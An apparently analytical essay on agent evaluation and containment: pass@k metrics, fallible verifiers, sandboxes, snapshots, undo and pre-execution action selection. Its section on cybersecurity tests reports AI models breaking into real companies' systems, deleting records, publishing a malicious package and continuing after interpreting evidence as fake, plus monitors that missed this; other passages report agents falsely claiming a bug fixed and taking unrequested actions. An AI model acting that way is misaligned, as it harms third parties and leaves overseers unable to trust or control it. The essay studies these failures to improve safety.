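The same agent scores well on pass@k and poorly on pass^k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) interprets this gap as a sign that success depends heavily on random exploration. Whether that is a problem depends on where the agent explores. In a resettable copy, the average of 1.94 failures per task uses some computing time, but in a live environment those failures are real events, and neither score includes them. Across 1,000 customer accounts, the agent would succeed on about 832 and make about 1,940 failed attempts on the live system.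 About 64% of the successes would come after at least one failure.

The same omission affects comparisons of cost. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from open-source software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap model, fixed 29.6% of the bugs in at least one of five attempts, at a total cost of $10.80, while a single attempt by GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39. The five attempts are a good deal for patches, because nobody has to install the bad ones. For an agent that emails customers, the comparison would also have to count the effects of the emails sent in failed attempts.

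*AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, uses pass^k on the grounds that repeated random retries are impractical in industry.

### What pass@k takes for granted

Each attempt needs a fresh start. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training of agents, tests each task three times and resets the environment and the agent's history each time, so nothing learned in one attempt carries over to the next. Containers and saved snapshots are the usual ways to reset the environment. Without a reset, the second attempt may be a different task. For example, if the first attempt has already sent the welcome email, a script that sends it is now wrong.

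Attempts must also not affect one another. Five agents working on the same live account at once could send five emails when the task calls for one, even if each would have acted correctly alone.

After several attempts, someone still has to recognise the successful one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues point out that pass@k equals the score of the best of k samples when an oracle that already knows the tests picks the sample. In their experiments, a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, picking one that passed the tests raised this to 77.5%. Picking the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token raised it only to 44.5%, about a sixth of the possible gain. Agents that fix real software bugs also lose much of the gain when a fallible verifier replaces the oracle.

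The settings that maximize pass@k can make live retrying worse. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that for one small model the best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. More randomness made individual attempts less reliable but increased the variety among them, and for pass@100 the added variety outweighed the lost reliability. An agent tuned this way would produce more failures when retrying on a live system.

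The formula also implies that any agent with some chance of success will succeed given enough attempts. *UpBench* (2025), which tests agents on real freelance jobs, rejects this and multiplies pass@k by a ceiling below 1, because spending limits, rate limits or a rule against some necessary action can stop an agent however often it tries. A single ceiling for a whole set of jobs is crude, but it's more accurate than a curve that always approaches 100%.

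### Using feedback to choose and to revise

*Execution feedback* is whatever an agent observes after running an action, such as test results or an error message. An agent can finish several attempts and use the feedback to choose among them, in which case the attempts stay independent. Or it can read the feedback from one attempt and write the next one differently, as in Reflexion. The probability of success within k attempts is then

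1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k)

where p_i is the probability that attempt i succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. Say the first attempt has a 30% chance. If error messages help the agent so much that its next two attempts have chances of 40% and 50%, three attempts succeed 79% of the time, compared with 66% for independent attempts. If instead each failure leaves a mess that reduces the chances to 20% and 10%, the total is only 50%. An agent that retries live gets both effects, so a pass@k measured on fresh copies could be too low or too high for it.

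*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the two kinds of repetition with a measure called PASS@(k, T), the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run allows up to T rounds of interaction with the environment. An agent that tries five times on a live system has made one long run, so k is 1 and its retries count toward the T rounds.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing among finished attempts with revising between rounds of attempts. The test was AutomationBench, a set of 600 office workflows scored from the saved state of the applications. An agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 22.3% of the tasks in one attempt and 31.2% when an evaluator inspected six finished attempts and picked one. The full method, which also used six attempts but split them into three rounds, completed 37.0%. Between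 rounds, the system used the evaluator's findings to revise both the agent's instructions and the evaluator's own checks.

So revising added about six points for the same number of attempts, although it also needed extra model calls to propose and review the changes. Part of the gain came from better selection, since the revised evaluator also picked better results from the original six attempts. Lin and colleagues warn that generating more attempts without changing the checks can preserve the same blind spots. A different search method with access to the benchmark's real scores reached 42.6%, which gives some idea of how many points were still lost without such an oracle.

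Feedback at each step matters most when later steps cannot reveal an earlier mistake. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of tasks with this property. It proves that without any check on correctness, an agent that resamples each step needs a number of model calls that grows like n log n, where n is the number of steps. With a perfect check after every step, the number of calls grows only in proportion to n.

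A fallible check can still help a lot. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right completes a 20-step task correctly 12% of the time without checks. If a verifier accepts 90% of right steps and 20% of wrong ones, and the agent redoes each step until the verifier accepts it, each accepted step is right about 98% of the time (0.81/0.83). The whole task then succeeds 61% of the time and takes about four extra tries on average.

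But slightly more than half of those extra tries would repeat a step that was already right. In a live environment, each of these would duplicate an action, and the 61% would no longer hold. Stroebl and colleagues consider wrongly rejected answers less of a problem than wrongly accepted ones because one can always generate more samples. This is reasonable for code but not for retries in a live environment.

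### When tests can replace the oracle

Tests work best as a replacement when they examine exactly what the user will receive and cover everything the user wanted from it. A formal proof comes closest to this, and Stroebl and colleagues treat a proof checker as an oracle. Tests of a software patch examine the patch the user will receive, but they often exercise only some of its behaviour. Tests of an email sent in a copy of the environment don't examine what the user will receive, because the real email still has to be sent.

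Iyengar's formula for best-of-N, given earlier, can be used to calculate how much an imperfect verifier lowers the success rate in the worked example. With five candidates, a 30% chance that each is correct, and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones, the agent picks a correct candidate 61% of the time, compared with a pass@5 of 83%. It picks a wrong one 32% of the time, and the verifier accepts nothing in the remaining 7%. Unlimited candidates would raise the success rate only to 66%.

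Many systems score the candidates and take the one with the highest score. For this case Iyengar derives the probability of success

N · p · E[H(Y)^(N−1)]

where Y is the score of a randomly drawn correct candidate and H(y) is the share of all candidates that score no higher than y. Any of the N candidates could be the winner. It has to be correct, and the other N − 1 all have to score lower. As N grows, only the very top of the range matters. If most of the highest-scoring candidates are wrong, because the verifier gives a few bad ones extreme scores, drawing more candidates eventually makes the choice worse.

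Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts were more useful when tests could identify the correct ones. On SWE-bench Lite, the share of bugs that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed at least once, as judged by the benchmark's tests, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On MATH, which had no tests to run, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share for which majority voting or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) picked a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

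The tests were also faulty. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, they gave different results when Brown and colleagues reran them on the same patch. In CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct. Some of these problems have several correct answers, but the tests accept only one. On those problems, an agent that samples until something passes relies partly on chance to match the answer the test's author chose.

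These faults can persist even with more capable models. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval's original tests to select programs and a much larger set of tests to judge them. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. Iyengar reports a result that sounds like the opposite, but presents it as a replication. It gives the share of wrong programs that passed the tests, which was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o.

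Both can be true, because one is a share of wrong programs and the other is a share of accepted programs. Suppose a weak model gets 10% of its programs right and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every right program. With Iyengar's two acceptance rates for wrong programs, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a much larger share of them. For an agent with access to a live system, a test suite that caught nearly all of an old model's errors may miss many of a new model's, so developers should measure the suite's error detection again after every upgrade.

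Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced how particular wrong patches passed tests. In one bug in Django, a web framework, a wrapper around an output stream ignored requests to flush (send any waiting text immediately). The official test writes some text, requests a flush, writes more text, and then checks whether the underlying stream was ever flushed. Qwen3-Coder-30B's patch flushed the stream on every write but still ignored flush requests. It passed because the writes had flushed the stream. When Gao cleared the record of flushes just before the request, the patch failed. It also crashed on streams that cannot flush, which the original code had handled.

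In another case, two models wrote the same patch for pytest, a testing tool. The patch passed the two tests they could see but failed the project's wider set of tests, so running more of the existing tests would have caught the error. That would not have helped with the Django patch, which passed every official test in the study. Gao's 118 repair runs, which used two fairly small open models on 31 tasks, show that a test can pass for a reason unrelated to what the user asked for, but not how common such cases are.

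Agents can also misread test output. After one patch broke the code that starts Django's tests, neither requested test suite produced a verdict, but the agent still reported the bug as fixed. In a separate experiment, Gao gave models records of test runs and asked what the records showed. All 122 verdicts the models returned were correct, but 16 of the answers got facts about the run wrong and another 11 claimed more than the tests supported.

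### Success signals that miss side effects

A test that correctly confirms the agent reached its goal may still miss everything else the agent did. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to compare shipping options for a car part at two online shops and, without being asked, added the part to a shopping cart. A verifier that checked only the comparison would not have detected this.

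The Universal Verifier generates a list of criteria from the task description alone, then scores the agent's run against them using screenshots. Because the criteria can't cover every possible error, the verifier checks the run a second time for unrequested actions with material effects. It almost always counts a run that contains one as a failure, even if the agent reached the goal.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with human judgments on two sets of runs. It accepted 1% and 8% of the runs that people had marked as failures in the two sets, while an older verifier from the WebVoyager benchmark accepted 45% and 60%. Giving the older verifier the same underlying model, GPT-5.2, cut its figures to 10% and 28%. These rates cover all kinds of failure, so they do not measure how well the second pass catches side effects.

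The Universal Verifier also rejected almost a third of the runs that people had marked as successes. That error rate is tolerable for scoring finished runs, its intended use. But an agent that used it to decide when to retry live would repeat nearly a third of the tasks it had already completed.

Comparing the whole final state with the intended one catches many side effects without anyone having to predict them. *τ-bench* does this with the shop's database, so an agent that returns the right item and also cancels another order fails. But the comparison covers only what the database records. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's rules by issuing a return without the customer's confirmation and still get full marks. The comparison would also miss an unwanted email unless the database logged messages.

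*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies the same strict comparison to 507 business tasks, with 20 trials of each, and reports both pass@k and pass^k. Both measures count a trial that cancelled the wrong order as the same failure as a trial that changed nothing. Pass@k disregards either failure if another trial in the group succeeds.

To measure live retry, a benchmark would have to not reset the database between attempts and make the comparison only once, after the last attempt. If one failure in seven in the worked example does damage that no later attempt can repair, the earlier formula for live retry (with p = 0.3 and f = 0.6) gives the agent a 69% chance of reaching the intended state within five attempts, while its pass@5 would still be 83%.

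## Sandboxes, snapshots and undo: containing failed attempts

Five attempts in fresh copies succeed more often than five attempts on a live system because each one starts clean. To get that advantage in practice, an agent needs a sandbox that provides four things:

- Isolation: nothing the agent does inside can change anything outside, whether through files, running programs or the network.
- Reset: the agent can return to a saved state quickly enough to do it often.
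- Fidelity: an action that works inside also works on the live system.
- Commit: a separate step carries the chosen result to the live system and leaves everything else behind.

Isolating a sandbox makes it less faithful to the live system. The most faithful copy of the customer system would use the real mail service and so would send real emails. A dummy mail service would prevent that but would not reproduce the timeouts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) raises the same trade-off for tests of hacking ability, where internet access makes a test more realistic but also more dangerous.

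The commit step needs its own checks. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that isolation alone cannot ensure that the final state is the one the user wanted. The live system may also have changed since the agent copied it, for example because someone has closed an account. Before committing, the agent should therefore check that the relevant live records have not changed since it made the copy.

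Isolating an agent's changes does not stop it from reading data. An agent working on a copy of the customer table can see every customer's details and could pass them on through any open channel. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate problem that needs its own rules about where data may go.

### Environments that nobody can save halfway

In a non-serializable environment, nobody can save and restore the state at an arbitrary moment, and actions change the state in place, possibly permanently. Zainullina and colleagues draw three consequences. The agent cannot roll back from state z_{t+1} to z_t. It cannot copy z_t to try two different actions from it and compare the results. It also cannot branch, which rules out methods such as Monte Carlo tree search that return to the same state repeatedly.

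A live website clearly fits this definition. The paper's main example, a coding agent working in a Docker container, fits it less obviously. Docker containers are a common kind of sandbox, and copying their files is easy, but the agent may also have started programs that are still running. CRIU, a tool for saving running programs, could not reliably preserve the memory these programs share or the channels between them. After a restore, programs could also have new ID numbers and lose their links to the programs that started them.

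One could instead start a fresh container and replay the actions a_0, …, a_{t−1}. This is slow because it repeats every build and test, and it may not lead to the same state. The effect of an action can depend on the clock, on the order in which the operating system runs programs, or on outside systems. For example, a command that installs the latest version of a package may install a different version the next day. Even if each action had a 99% chance of doing exactly what it did before, replaying 50 of them would reproduce the state only about 60% of the time.

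The agent can still start over, so it can make several complete runs and keep one. On 50 software bugs, Zainullina and colleagues raised their own model's success rate from 22.8% to 37.6% by having a critic pick the best of ten runs. But the agent cannot go back to step 30 and try a different step 31. If it makes a mistake at step 31 that it can't repair, it loses the 30 good steps too.

### Tree search that depends on resets

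*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a web agent that can return to earlier pages. The agent keeps a list of the pages it has reached, picks the most promising one, tries up to five actions from it and adds the resulting pages to the list. GPT-4o uses screenshots to rate each page 1 if the task is done, 0.5 if the agent is on track and 0 if not, and the system averages 20 such ratings. After rating 20 pages, or finding one with a high enough score, the agent moves to the best page found.

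The agent returns to an earlier page by resetting the website and replaying its steps, because the browser's back button can lose text the agent has typed. Unlike Zainullina and colleagues, Koh and colleagues could rely on replay because they worked with self-hosted websites and modelled them as deterministic, meaning the same actions always lead to the same page.

Tree search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. These scores come from an older generation of models, but the comparison between tree search and repeated complete runs is still useful. On a subset of 200 tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search. Picking the best of several complete runs levelled off at about 30% after seven runs. Tree search reached 32.0% when it could rate five pages per search, which took about as much computing as five complete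 runs, and 37.0% when it could rate 20. So it seems to help to abandon a bad path partway and keep the good steps before it.

Replay would make matters worse on a real shop's website, where the agent cannot take back an order. If the path back to a page included placing an order, the agent would place another one every time it returned.

Koh and colleagues suggest blocking actions that a classifier predicts to be destructive, writing rules by hand for known dangers, or searching in a world model instead of the live environment. With a classifier, the search's safety still depends on prediction, and any destructive action the classifier misses will run for real. Tree search at least allows each action to be checked separately, whereas a method that scores complete runs can't judge a run until it has finished.

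### Snapshots, forks and commits

By 2026, several research groups had built sandboxes that can return to intermediate states. The basic operations are *snapshot*, which saves a state; *rollback*, which returns to it; *fork*, which starts an independent copy from it; and *commit*, which makes one copy's changes the official ones.

Wang and Zheng (2026) do this for files in *Fork, Explore, Commit*. Their system, BranchFS, uses *copy-on-write*, which means that all branches share the original files and a branch gets its own copy of a file only when it changes that file. Creating a branch therefore took only about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing one megabyte of changes took 2.1 milliseconds.

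BranchFS makes the original read-only while branches exist. The first branch to commit applies all its changes at once, and the system invalidates the others because they started from a version that is no longer current. This "first commit wins" rule avoids merging conflicting changes, but a wrong patch that passes the tests will win if it finishes before a correct one. The library that comes with BranchFS has a best-of-N option that compares the candidates before committing one. A company cannot freeze its customer database while an agent experiments, although freezing the original is harmless in a programmer's own folder.

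BranchFS covers only files. Wang and Zheng also propose a Linux operation called branch() that would manage running programs, but they have not implemented it. Neither covers network traffic, messages between programs or commands to devices. For these, they suggest holding outgoing actions until a branch commits and discarding them if it does not. This would work for the welcome email, because three scripts could each queue an email and only the winning script's would be sent. It would not work when the agent needs a reply before it can continue, such as the reference number returned by a payment.

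*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) forks running programs as well. The container runs on an ordinary program that substitutes for the core of the operating system. This program holds process numbers, open files and internal network connections as data in its own memory, so it can copy them. The forks share memory until one of them changes it.

The tests used chip-design software, which takes a long time to load. Copying a session by saving and reloading it took 86.5 seconds, while forking it took 1.03. Six forked copies, each with its own changes, used 12.2 GB of memory instead of 27.9. In another test, ten rounds of checks on a large design took 2.5 hours instead of 23.7. The tests replayed fixed workloads without a language model, so they show that agents could search much faster, but not how much better their designs would be.

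Whether an environment is non-serializable depends partly on the available tools. TimeTravelContainer can fork much of the state that Zainullina and colleagues could not reliably save in Docker, though not a website that someone else runs.

### Copying everything a session depends on

Forking only one part of a system can do damage if that part is connected to another. Ang and colleagues describe an agent working in Python with an open connection to a database. If the system forks only the Python program, both forks write to the same database, and each fork's changes appear in the other. If it forks only the database, the Python program keeps outdated information about the tables. A correct copy has to include everything the session currently depends on, but copying the whole machine every time would be slow.

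Some databases already offer branches. Ang and colleagues built the benchmark BranchBench to test whether these could support an agent's search. It repeatedly creates a branch, changes something in it and evaluates the result. They tested Neon, Xata, Tiger, Dolt and PostgreSQL, and none completed the benchmark, even at a modest size. In the databases designed for branching, reading data became 5 to 4,000 times slower, depending on how many branches existed and how many were in use at once. In the databases designed for fast queries, creating a branch took 25 to 1,500 times longer.

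Neon completed 3% of a 1,000-step tree search before reaching its limit on simultaneous branches. A PostgreSQL-compatible version of Dolt completed 17% in two hours. Ang and colleagues explain that these products are designed for a few long-lived branches made by people, while a searching agent makes hundreds or thousands of brief ones. An agent comparing only three scripts for the welcome email would strain them far less.

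### Undo as a fallback

An agent cannot fork an outside service, such as a payment company's systems, to experiment on it, so the fallback is to make a change for real and reverse it if it turns out to be wrong. The standard method dates from 1987, when the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described *sagas*. A saga divides a long job into steps T₁, …, Tₙ and pairs each step Tᵢ with a *compensating* step Cᵢ. For example, the compensating step for booking a flight is cancelling the booking. If the job fails after step j, the system runs Cⱼ, …, C₁ to undo the completed steps in reverse order. This does not necessarily restore the original state. Cancelling the booking frees the seat, but the airline may have turned somebody away in the meantime.

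*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines compensation with snapshots. Each snapshot contains the sandbox's files and running programs and marks a position in the log of calls to remote services. To roll back, the system reverses every later remote call, most recent first, and then restores the files and programs. Restoring only the files and programs could leave them inconsistent with the remote services. For example, an agent that had cleaned up a remote database and written a report on its changes would lose the report, but the database would stay changed.

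Planarian keeps the agent's memory of the abandoned attempt, so the agent can learn from it. It also adds a note saying that a rollback occurred, because the agent's history still describes changes that no longer exist.

So far, the remote part works only for SQL databases. When the agent sends a command that changes rows, Planarian saves their old values, runs the command and records which rows are new, in a single transaction. It rejects any remote call it has no way to reverse. It would therefore block the welcome email, which is safe but leaves the task undone. Parallel search is also limited. A forked sandbox cannot use a remote service that supports compensation but not branches, because the forks would interfere with each other.

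Planarian added 1% to 3% to the time tasks took, mainly because it takes most snapshots while the agent waits for the language model. Ordinary full snapshots added 20% on one set of tasks and 59% on another. In a test on video games, an agent that could roll back scored 15 times as high in Mario as one without Planarian, and 1.4 times as high in two other games. Some of that gain did not come from rollback, since an agent whose game Planarian saved but never restored also outscored the one without Planarian. Taking the snapshots may have changed the timing of the games.

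| System | Files | Running programs | Remote services |
|---|---|---|---|
| BranchFS | Yes | Proposed only | No |
| TimeTravelContainer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planarian | Yes | Yes | SQL databases, by compensation; rejects calls it cannot reverse |
| Branching databases (Neon, Dolt) | No | No | Their own data only |

Patil and colleagues rely more heavily on undo. They argue that people often find it easier to check the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so their system, GoEx, lets the agent act first and gives the user a way to reverse the result. For a database, GoEx can hold a transaction open until the user approves it, which guarantees a clean reversal but may keep other users waiting. It can instead have the language model write a command that reverses the change, which avoids the wait but doesn't guarantee a clean reversal.

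Even a simple action can be hard to reverse. To undo a batch of chat messages, for example, the model needs the number of messages to delete. GoEx can test a reversal on a small mock database, but the language model writes both the reversal and the database, so it could make the same mistake in each. For calls to online services, GoEx records which reversals worked to try to limit the model to one mistake, but even one may be unacceptable on a live system.

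When an action cannot be undone, GoEx limits what the agent can reach. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to have access to a bank account. GoEx gives the agent access only to the service named in the user's request, which it identifies by a simple text match. This would not prevent the mistake in the paper's opening example, in which an assistant with access to a user's email sends a sensitive message to the wrong person.

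STRATUS, a 2025 agent system for operating cloud services, also makes its actions reversible. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) compares STRATUS's safety rule, transactional no-regression, to a rollback mechanism. According to the review, most of the evidence for this and similar practices comes from code repositories and test environments. The review found only one study of agent applications in production.

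The earlier three-outcome model illustrates how much undo could help. Suppose the agent notices and completely reverses 80% of the harmful attempts, and can then try again. Those attempts then count as harmless failures, whose probability rises from 0.4 to 0.48, while the probability of harm falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The agent now succeeds within three live tries with probability 0.86 and does lasting harm with probability 0.034, compared with 0.78 and 0.156 without undo. Its success rate is close to the 0.875 for three trials in a perfect copy. If the agent can reverse only 40% of the harmful attempts, the probability of lasting harm is 0.098.

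An agent also has to know that an action happened before reversing it. If an error hides whether a charge to an account went through, as in an example from *UndoBench*, a refund may return money that the customer never paid. If the original request is delayed, it could take effect after the agent has tried to cancel it. Undo therefore needs the same keys and checks as retrying.

### Restoring a record and cancelling its consequences

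Even a perfect undo reverses only the agent's own change. Suppose an agent sets the price of a product to $1 by mistake and restores the correct price ten minutes later. The price table is now as it was, but customers may have bought the product for $1, and the shop has to honor or cancel those orders. If orders arrive at random, averaging six an hour, the chance of at least one during those ten minutes is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. If the agent corrects the mistake within a minute, the chance is about 10%. So on a system that other people use, the value of an undo depends on how quickly somebody notices the mistake.

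Undoing a change can also destroy other people's work. If a colleague corrects a customer's address after the agent has edited the same row, restoring the old row erases the correction. Planarian guarantees a consistent state on the assumption that nobody else affects the data the agent can read or change. That assumption is reasonable for a private test database but not for a shared customer table.

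Some actions matter mainly because of their effect on other people. In an example from Ang and colleagues, an agent that files a tax return could send a corrected one, but the tax authority would already have the first. Similarly, an agent can apologize for an email, but the recipient may already have read it. Agents can reduce this risk by doing the reversible work first. For the new customer, that means activating the account, checking that the activation worked, and only then sending the email.

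### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

All of these methods assume that the sandbox is closed, but it was open in the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, had built all the exercises. The prompts ruled out an internet connection, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left one open without either of them knowing. The prompts also did not say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

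In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company and broke into its systems. It obtained login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to the September assessment, it also deleted records. The model's written reasoning eventually identified the company as real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason.

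In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database. In the third case, an internal research model could not reach its intended target, searched elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it could not abort its task.

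Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Six of those runs, about one in 23,500, had reached real organizations' systems. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of them. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. The July review missed the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases as serious.

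OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw to escape their test environment, whereas the Claude models used a connection that was already open. In July, Anthropic took this difference as a sign that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had been wrong about their surroundings, perhaps understandably, since the prompt told them they had no internet access.

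Two months later, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing the task. One reason is an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not change the model's behavior much, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the run, without the earlier context, were also much more likely to say the results came from a real system.

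The research model's decision to stop may have been partly luck, since in most reruns it continued the attack. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues researchers added that nobody had authorized the attack, which made it much less likely to go ahead.

Anthropic also recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In 150 runs of an exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had taken something about the situation to be fake, and the situation was in fact simulated. The rates are probably higher than in normal use because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior.

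An agent that thinks its actions have no real effect may try things it would never do on a live system. Allowing this is much of the point of a sandbox, but it also makes a leak to the live system so dangerous. Suppose an agent tries something harmful in 30% of runs when it thinks it is in a copy and in 1% when it knows it is live. The copy is still safer as long as it leaks in fewer than one run in 30. Most sandboxes should easily stay below that rate on average, but leaks tend to come in batches because one misconfiguration can affect every run that uses the same setup.

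Anthropic thinks properly isolated test environments would have prevented all four incidents. Its July report says the two companies should have checked every route to the internet before starting and monitored the tests as they ran. It also suggests telling the model which systems it may attack. A test that needs the internet can't be cut off from it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes the company's own cases from one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there.

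A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can make the same mistake as the model. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic also tested a classifier that its coding product uses to judge each action before it runs. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The classifier was instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity, and the research model's attack looked unusually like a normal exercise.

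## Choosing an action by a verifier's score before it is executed

Resettable copies and undo both depend on the environment, which has to offer either a copy to experiment in or a way to reverse a change. An agent needs neither if a verifier compares its candidate actions before any of them runs. Each turn then goes as follows:

1. The agent's model reads the history and proposes N candidate actions.
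2. The verifier scores each candidate, or picks one from the list, using only the history and the text of the candidates.
3. The agent executes the top candidate and discards the others.
4. The result joins the history, and the next turn starts.

This method is the one-step lookahead that Zainullina and colleagues used, although it doesn't simulate the next step. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls it turn-level best-of-N. It requires little change to an existing agent. *Mid-Harness* (2026) studies the same idea and does the sampling and scoring inside the function that calls the model, so the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop, still receives one action per turn.

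Unlike choosing an action before it is executed, choosing among N finished trajectories requires N complete runs, each in its own copy of the environment. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on somebody's own computer usually has no copies to use, because its environment is the computer itself.

The drawback of scoring actions before they run is that the verifier has to predict each action's effect, which a verifier reading a finished run can take from the record.

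### When the choice improves the agent

The verifier should estimate the *action-value* Q(s, a), where s is the agent's history so far and a is a candidate action. When a run either succeeds or fails, Q(s, a) is the probability that it will succeed if the agent takes action a now and then chooses later actions in its usual way, without a verifier. The average of Q(s, a) over the actions the agent would usually take is V(s), its chance of success from this point without a verifier. The *advantage* of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s).

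A verifier with exact Q values that always picked the best available action could never make the agent worse. Real verifiers make mistakes, but Bhandari and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. On average, over the states the new policy visits, the chosen actions must be at least as good as the ones the old policy would have taken. The verifier can therefore choose badly in some states if better choices in others compensate.

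They also split the average advantage into g − ε, where g is what a perfect selector would gain by choosing among N candidates, and ε is how much of that gain the real selector loses through its mistakes.

Suppose half of an agent's proposals are good and lead to success 80% of the time, and the other half are bad and lead to success 40% of the time. The average success rate V is then 0.60. With three candidates, a perfect selector picks a good one unless all three are bad, which raises the average to 0.75, so the possible gain g is 0.15. A selector that picks a good candidate in 70% of the cases where the three include both kinds reaches 0.66. It falls short of the perfect selector by ε = 0.09 but still improves on V by six percentage points. If it picks a good candidate in only 40% of those cases, the average is 0.57, which is lower than with no selector.

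The condition applies to the states the new policy visits, and a verifier trained on the old policy's runs may have little training data from those states. The verifier can also come to overrate the actions it picks. Zainullina and colleagues saw signs of this in their critic, whose average score for failing runs rose when it guided the agent.

Another limitation is that Q reflects only what the reward measures. If the reward is 1 when the account is active and 0 otherwise, sending a second welcome email does not lower Q. The proof would also hold for a reward that subtracted a penalty for side effects, but the verifier would then have to predict side effects as well as success.

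### A critic trained for the purpose

Zainullina and colleagues trained their critic on 80,000 recorded runs, both successful and failed. Using it to choose among four candidate actions per turn raised their Qwen-based agent's success rate on 50 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified from 22.8% to 32.4%. This was about two-thirds of the gain from picking the best of ten complete runs, described earlier. Combining the two methods raised the rate to 44.1%.

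These figures include restarts that did not depend on the critic. If a run ended without the agent submitting a fix, for example because it ran out of context, Zainullina and colleagues restarted it in a fresh container, up to ten more times. Without these restarts, the agent's success rate rose from 16.2% to 26.8% with lookahead and to 41.7% with both methods, so lookahead added about ten points with or without them.

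The critic also raised GPT-4o's score from 22.0% to 29.2%, even though it had not been trained on that agent. Adding candidates beyond about eight per turn did not help further, which Zainullina and colleagues attribute to their critic's limited ability to distinguish between them.

### A general-purpose model as the selector

Training a critic takes thousands of runs, so Bhandari and colleagues tested whether an existing language model could serve as one. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, such as setting up a web server or repairing a compiler, which an agent completes by typing commands. The agents ran on Qwen3.6-35B or the larger K2-Horizon-375B. At every turn, one of two stronger models, Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read the history and the list of candidate actions and picked one action.

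| Agent's model | Candidates per turn | Tasks solved | Average turns | Output tokens, relative to no selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40–41 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |

Runs were about 40% to 50% shorter, but the extra candidates and the selector's reasoning still multiplied token use. Kimi-K3 solves about 88% of these tasks when it acts as the agent, according to public results that used a different harness, so anyone with access to it would probably do better using it as the agent than having it supervise a weaker model. Bhandari and colleagues did not test a selector weaker than the agent.

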